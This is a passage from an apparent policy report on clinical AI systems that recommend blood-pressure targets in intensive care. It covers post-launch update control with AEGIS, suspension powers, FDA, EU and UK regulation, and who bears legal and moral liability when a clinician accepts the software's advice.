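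A comparison group treated without the system would give better evidence. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) lists ethical, regulatory, clinical and practical obstacles to such groups. The ethical objection is weak when a target recommender's benefit is unproven, because usual care may be as good or better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour randomising caregivers to work with or without a model. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is easier, but other changes in care can distort the result.

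### AEGIS

Updating the model is the usual remedy for drift, but an update can introduce new faults. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) describes a system for controlling updates, developed at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden. The system is meant to help manufacturers document changes for American and European regulators.

AEGIS first tests the model on each new batch of patients, then adds that batch to the training data. It also tests every version on the same separate group of patients, who are never used for training. AEGIS then runs a series of checks in order and stops at the first one that applies. The main checks from a test with a sepsis prediction model are listed below. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases the model finds.

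| Result for the new version | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the reference version | Clinical review |
| 30 to 70 per cent of monitored inputs have shifted | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| All checks passed | Approve |

A separate alarm for the version already in use goes off if that version does badly on the newest patients, if its performance falls well below its earlier level, or if more than 90 per cent of the monitored inputs have shifted. AEGIS can therefore approve a new version and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time. The most serious result is an alarm together with rejection of the new version, because the version in use is at risk and there is no safe replacement.

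Afdideh and colleagues ran the sepsis test on data from 20,336 patients at one hospital. AEGIS approved the initial model and the next five versions. They then constructed harder cases. AEGIS gave conditional approval when they added patients from another hospital, and called for clinical review when sensitivity fell from 0.723 to 0.702. After they corrupted a batch of 25,000 records, sensitivity dropped to 0.428, and AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm. Because they designed these cases to trigger particular decisions, the results show that the rules work as intended but don't show whether AEGIS would catch unplanned faults.

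AEGIS made one questionable decision when it approved a version with a sensitivity of 0.697, although it had sent the version with 0.702 to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the approved version would also have gone to review if the alarm had not been active. They argue that problems with the old version strengthen the case for releasing a new one. For a system that influences vasopressor doses, it would be safer for the hospital to use neither version until clinicians have reviewed the new one.

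Afdideh and colleagues also tested whether AEGIS could detect real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, every batch from the second hospital had a higher drift score than any batch from the first, but none reached the 30 per cent threshold. With 200 patients, 11 per cent of batches reached it, and with 500, all did, without false alarms. An intensive care unit with 20 suitable patients a month would need more than two years to collect 500. Even with 1,000 patients, no batch reached the 90 per cent threshold for the alarm.

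A second test used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans from groups of patients with real differences between them. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because they did worse than the best version already approved, although all five were above the minimum standard.

Neither test involved live use, and AEGIS doesn't directly detect concept drift. It also needs known correct answers, such as whether a patient developed sepsis or where a tumour ends, which patient records don't contain for blood pressure targets. AEGIS could still detect changes in a target recommender's inputs, but the recommender's developers would need to replace sensitivity with other checks, such as limits on drug exposure and tests on the dangerous scenarios used before launch.

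### Who can suspend a system

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work after launch between developers, who track drift and software stability, and hospitals, which check that clinicians can use the system safely. Neither can do the other's job, because a developer may see the same fault at ten hospitals, while a nurse may be the first to notice that one patient's dose has doubled.

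The power to stop the system should reflect this. One workable arrangement is as follows.

| Who | What they can stop | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse or doctor | The target for one patient | A rising dose, a new condition or a doubtful reading |
| Senior doctor in charge of the unit | All recommendations in the unit | One clearly dangerous target, or wrong units or missing data |
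| Hospital safety committee | The system throughout the hospital | Rising drug exposure, more adverse events or harm in one patient group |
| Developer | A software version at every hospital | A fault that other hospitals could share |

The committee shouldn't wait for statistical proof of harm. If the system raised the rate of new atrial fibrillation from 2.8 to 6.7 per cent, the difference seen in SEPSISPAM, a hospital would need about 470 patients before launch and 470 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. At 20 patients a month, the second group would take almost two years to collect. A change in dose should become clear sooner, because every patient on a vasopressor has a dose and only a few develop the arrhythmia. The committee can therefore agree on a limit in advance, such as a 15 per cent rise in median noradrenaline that a change in the mix of patients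 doesn't explain. In the invented example, the hospital would pass that limit by month 6.

Duke Health in North Carolina has a committee that reviews algorithms at set stages. Afdideh and colleagues think such committees complement automatic monitoring, because software can flag a breach but people have to investigate its cause.

Restarting should require more evidence than stopping. If a model on PACS-AI breaches a limit, the platform returns it to a silent run for retesting, then goes back to an earlier version if the problem remains. A hospital could do the same with a target recommender if it first checks that the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. During the silent run, doctors would choose targets themselves, producing new records that the system's advice had not influenced.

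## Regulation and responsibility when a clinician decides last

A hospital can limit the targets a system recommends. A regulator may also have to examine the software, depending mainly on whether it counts as a medical device and how much harm a wrong output could do. American, European and British rules do not distinguish between software that recommends a target and software that recommends a dose, so a developer can't avoid regulation just by leaving the dose to clinicians.

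### Four conditions in American law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The statute, which the federal publishing site GovInfo reproduces, sets four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
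2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, so a developer may find another way to meet the fourth condition.

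### A blood pressure target under the four conditions

An arterial line measures blood pressure continuously. The FDA counts a single blood pressure result as medical information, but repeated measurements from a monitoring system as a pattern. In the agency's examples, software that checks hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate for signs of deterioration is a device, as is software that estimates the size of a heart attack from several blood tests over 24 hours. Software that reads one set of blood results a day and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt.

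STRIVE-MAP updates its recommended band in real time, so it almost certainly analyses a pattern. Weng and colleagues' glucose system works in hourly steps and uses the patient's glucose history, so it probably does too. Both would then fail the first condition, and the FDA's examples suggest they would fail the second for the same reason.

Under the third condition, the FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A screen that shows only "70 to 75 mmHg" looks like a specific treatment output, while one that shows all five bands with the estimated outcome for each is closer to a ranked list. However, physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment chose poor treatments more often when the software listed them.

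Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the agency can withdraw this allowance for a product or a whole category. Target recommenders would seldom qualify for it, because they are only useful when doctors could reasonably choose among several targets.

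**Reviewing the basis.** To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, the method, the patients whose data they used and the validation results. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. A matching system could do this fairly well by showing how many similar patients each band is based on and how they differ from the woman with pneumonia. It would be harder for Weng and colleagues' system, which groups patients by 32 compressed numbers that a doctor can't interpret. The requirement is looser than in the 2022 guidance. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, a summary of the general approach is now enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation.

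In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias, which it defines to include failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

A developer could argue that a pressure target is not time-critical, because the Edinburgh doctors seldom changed it and a team can discuss it on a morning round. The argument is weaker for a recommendation that changes every hour, and in the first hour of shock, when the nurse needs a target immediately. The FDA also seems to interpret urgency broadly, since its examples of software that supports time-critical decisions include software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings.

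The table applies the conditions to three designs. It is an interpretation of the guidance, and the FDA could reach different conclusions.

| Condition | STRIVE-MAP's real-time band | The EXPRESS model's oxygen target, set once | Software that averages old blood pressure readings, as in REACT SHOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image, signal or pattern | Fails | Arguable | Probably meets |
| Medical information only | Fails | Arguable | Probably meets |
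| Options, not a directive | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Basis open to review in time | Probably fails | Doubtful | Probably meets |

The AI Clinician, which recommends doses from repeated measurements in shock, would not qualify for an exemption, for much the same reasons as STRIVE-MAP. A simple calculation from a few old readings comes closest to qualifying, because a doctor can check it by hand.

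Under the statute, the FDA can bring exempt software back under the device rules if the agency finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must publish its evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, how far the software is meant to support clinical judgement, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the advice, and who will use the software and where.

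### American proposals

In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The paper doesn't change the law, and STRIVE-MAP isn't generative, but the agency's approach could influence later rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the general idea. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a framework that assesses devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A target recommender would score low for independence and high for consequences.

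Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The oxygen model, which runs inside Vanderbilt's own health record system for EXPRESS, might fall under such rules.

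### Device class and the AI Act in the European Union

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The regulation has no exemption like the American one for advice that a doctor can review.

| Possible effect of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
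| Anything less serious | IIa |

In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device or its manufacturer before the device goes on sale, and the assessment is strictest for class III.

A wrong blood pressure target can contribute to a death, so Rule 11, read literally, puts a target recommender in class III. For patients in a critical condition, however, guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group suggests class IIb for software that drives treatment decisions and class IIa for software that only informs them. Class IIb or III seems more appropriate for a target recommender, because once the doctor accepts the target, it guides every change of dose, possibly for days. A developer could argue for class IIa on the grounds that a doctor has to order the target and a nurse has to find the dose.

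The AI Act adds a second set of duties. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover and require to be independently assessed. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the 2026 political agreement on amending the Act kept medical devices in this regime. An AI target recommender in class IIa or above would therefore be high-risk. The Act also covers developers outside the EU who sell into it, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

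The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude, for example, functions that only assist users or improve performance. This change is unlikely to help the developer of a stand-alone target recommender, because the software is itself the medical device, not a component of one.

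The Omnibus also postpones the duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law, including medical devices. Until 2 August 2028, a target recommender must comply with the Medical Device Regulation but not with the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

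Article 14, on human oversight, is one of those requirements. Developers will have to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions particularly for systems that recommend decisions. Making refusal as easy as acceptance and letting the nurse pause a recommendation would help a target recommender meet these requirements.

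Awareness is a modest requirement, however, since doctors who have been taught about AI still follow bad advice. The Omnibus also weakens a related duty in Article 4. Developers and hospitals had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The rules for medical devices could still change. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's list of product laws. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, the proposal would make device law the main law for AI-enabled devices and add AI-specific requirements to it.

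### The United Kingdom and the NHS safety standards

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Its guidance generally treats decision-support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation, but usually not if it only presents reference material. A program that recommended a blood pressure target by averaging a patient's past readings could therefore be a device in Britain, even if it were exempt in the United States.

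The 2002 regulations are based on older European law without Rule 11, and they put much software in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has proposed moving more software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, but the commission's advice has no legal force until the government acts on it.

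The NHS in England also has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Manufacturers and deploying organisations must each keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use.

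For a target recommender, the manufacturer's and hospital's hazard logs should both include the possibility that the system recommends a harmful target and staff correctly reach it. The manufacturer can reduce this hazard by excluding some patients, and the hospital by setting dose thresholds. Assessing it fully requires the hospital's knowledge of how busy the unit is and the manufacturer's knowledge of how the model was built.

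Habli and colleagues see it as a weakness that developers complete most safety cases before a system goes into use. Once staff start to follow the system's advice, it changes the setting that the safety case described. The researchers want developers to keep revising the case with data from use, which for a target recommender would include drug doses and refused recommendations.

### Who could be sued

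Suppose a system recommends a MAP of 80 mmHg for the woman with pneumonia, and her doctor accepts the target on the morning round. The nurse reaches 80 with an ordinary dose of noradrenaline and keeps her there for two days, within every limit the hospital has set, and the woman later dies. The developers then discover that the system favoured 80 because many past patients at that pressure had needed no drug to reach it, which nobody at the bedside could have known.

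*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) examines who would be liable under English law. The easiest claim to bring is one for negligence against the doctor. The employer usually pays, because employers are answerable for the wrongs of their staff (vicarious liability), but the court must first find that a member of staff was at fault. The patient's family could also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training on the system.

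A claim against the developer is harder. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product. The Act's test for a defect also applies at the time of supply, so it is poorly suited to software that is later updated. Producers also have a defence based on the state of knowledge at the time. If the doctor is found liable, she can seek a contribution from the developer, but the software contract may exclude this.

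Lawton and colleagues therefore warn that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing liability for a system that they didn't design and can't examine. They compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car who has to take over less than a second before a crash. The comparison fits a target recommender poorly in one respect, because a doctor usually has hours to reconsider a target. But the extra time wouldn't help her find an error in how the developers compared past patients.

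Leaving the dose to clinicians could make the problem worse. With a closed-loop system, the pump's records would show the software raising the dose, whereas with a target recommender they show a doctor's order and a nurse's dose changes, even though the mistake that caused them is in the software. The nurse has a good defence because she carried out a lawful order competently. The doctor's position is less certain. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as this doctor did, and although many consultants accept a higher target in chronic high blood pressure, some would choose one below 80 mmHg.

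Even if the family proves negligence, they must show that it probably caused the death. In OPTPRESS, 39.3 per cent of patients with the higher target died, 10.7 percentage points more than with the lower one. If the higher target saved nobody, it caused about 10.7 / 39.3, or 27 per cent, of the deaths in its group. The family would need more than 50 per cent if they had only these figures, so a target that kills many patients could lead to few successful claims for their deaths, whoever the defendant is. For new atrial fibrillation in SEPSISPAM, the same calculation gives (6.7 − 2.8) / 6.7, or 58 per cent, which would be enough to show causation.

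Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, expect that American patients will also struggle to bring such claims, let alone win them, until the law adapts to AI. They advise hospitals to reduce their own risk by negotiating carefully with developers over licences. Individual doctors and nurses don't usually take part in those negotiations. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas warn that AI meant to assist doctors could increase their legal risk and emotional strain (reported in Medical Economics, 2025).

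Lawton and colleagues suggest reforms, which are their opinions and not current law. They discuss insurance schemes in which clinicians and developers would share the risk, and extending product liability to software. The EU has since adopted a directive that covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it doesn't apply in England.

Lawton and colleagues also suggest a different design that shows the predicted effect of each option, such as each pressure band, and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. This would give the doctor a more active role, and they think the doctor would then be more comfortable accepting liability. But in the woman's case, the estimates for all the bands would contain the same error, so the doctor would probably still choose 80.

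### Control and knowledge

A person can be morally responsible without being legally liable, and vice versa. Habli and colleagues consider only moral responsibility, using the AI Clinician as their example. They start with two conditions that date back to Aristotle and that many philosophers accept. A person is responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. A person who lost control through recklessness, or was ignorant through negligence, is not excused.

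A doctor who accepts the AI Clinician's dose controls the final decision, but she has delegated the interpretation of the patient's data to a system whose reasoning she can't follow or change. Habli and colleagues argue that this weakens her control and her knowledge. For example, the system may recommend more fluid because the records don't show all of a patient's fluid losses, even though the doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

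They say the system adds little if the doctor works out her own answer every time, but her responsibility for the result is weaker still if she accepts the system's advice blindly. They conclude that developers and safety engineers should share moral responsibility, although nobody involved fully meets both conditions.

A doctor can judge a recommended blood pressure target more easily than the AI Clinician's doses, which aren't chosen to reach any particular pressure. She knows what a target of 80 mmHg means and can compare it with the one she would have chosen, but she can't see why the system recommended it.

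| | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The dose, within the doctor's order | The pressure and dose, but not why the target is 80 |
| Doctor | The target | The patient and usual practice, but not the error in the estimate |
| Hospital | Whether and how staff use the system | The developer's evidence and its own patients' results |
| Developer | The data and method | The method, and any errors that proper testing would reveal |

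The nurse is responsible for titrating carefully, which she did well, but hardly for the choice of target. The developer had the most control over the error, and not knowing about it is a poor excuse if a comparison with published trials would have revealed it and the developer never made one.

### Keeping responsibility with the clinician

Others think the clinician should remain responsible for the final decision. NHS guidance in England, as Lawton and colleagues describe it, requires a healthcare professional to make that decision and warns that they may be held legally accountable for it. The Hospitalist, an American trade publication, quotes a speaker who says clinicians are "still liable for making a bad decision, even if AI is driving that."

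There are good reasons to hold the doctor responsible. She can examine the patient, knows things that aren't in the data, and has the authority to refuse the recommendation. If she could always blame the software, she would have less reason to question it. Habli and colleagues themselves say that accountability guards against complacency and supports patients' trust. Doctors also already rely on tools they can't inspect, such as automatic readings of heart tracings, and remain responsible for the treatment they choose.

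On this view, the doctor is responsible for ordering a target of 80 mmHg because she could have ordered 65, and the nurse is responsible for how the order was carried out. This would be fair if the woman's notes had described a leaking aortic valve and the doctor had known that the system didn't read such notes, because she would then have had the knowledge and authority to prevent the harm. It is much less fair when the error is in the developers' analysis, because better judgement at the bedside would not have revealed it.

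The nurse's responsibility also depends on what the hospital allows her to do. If the hospital expected her to keep raising the dose until the pressure reached the target, however much drug that took, it would bear much of the responsibility for any overtreatment.
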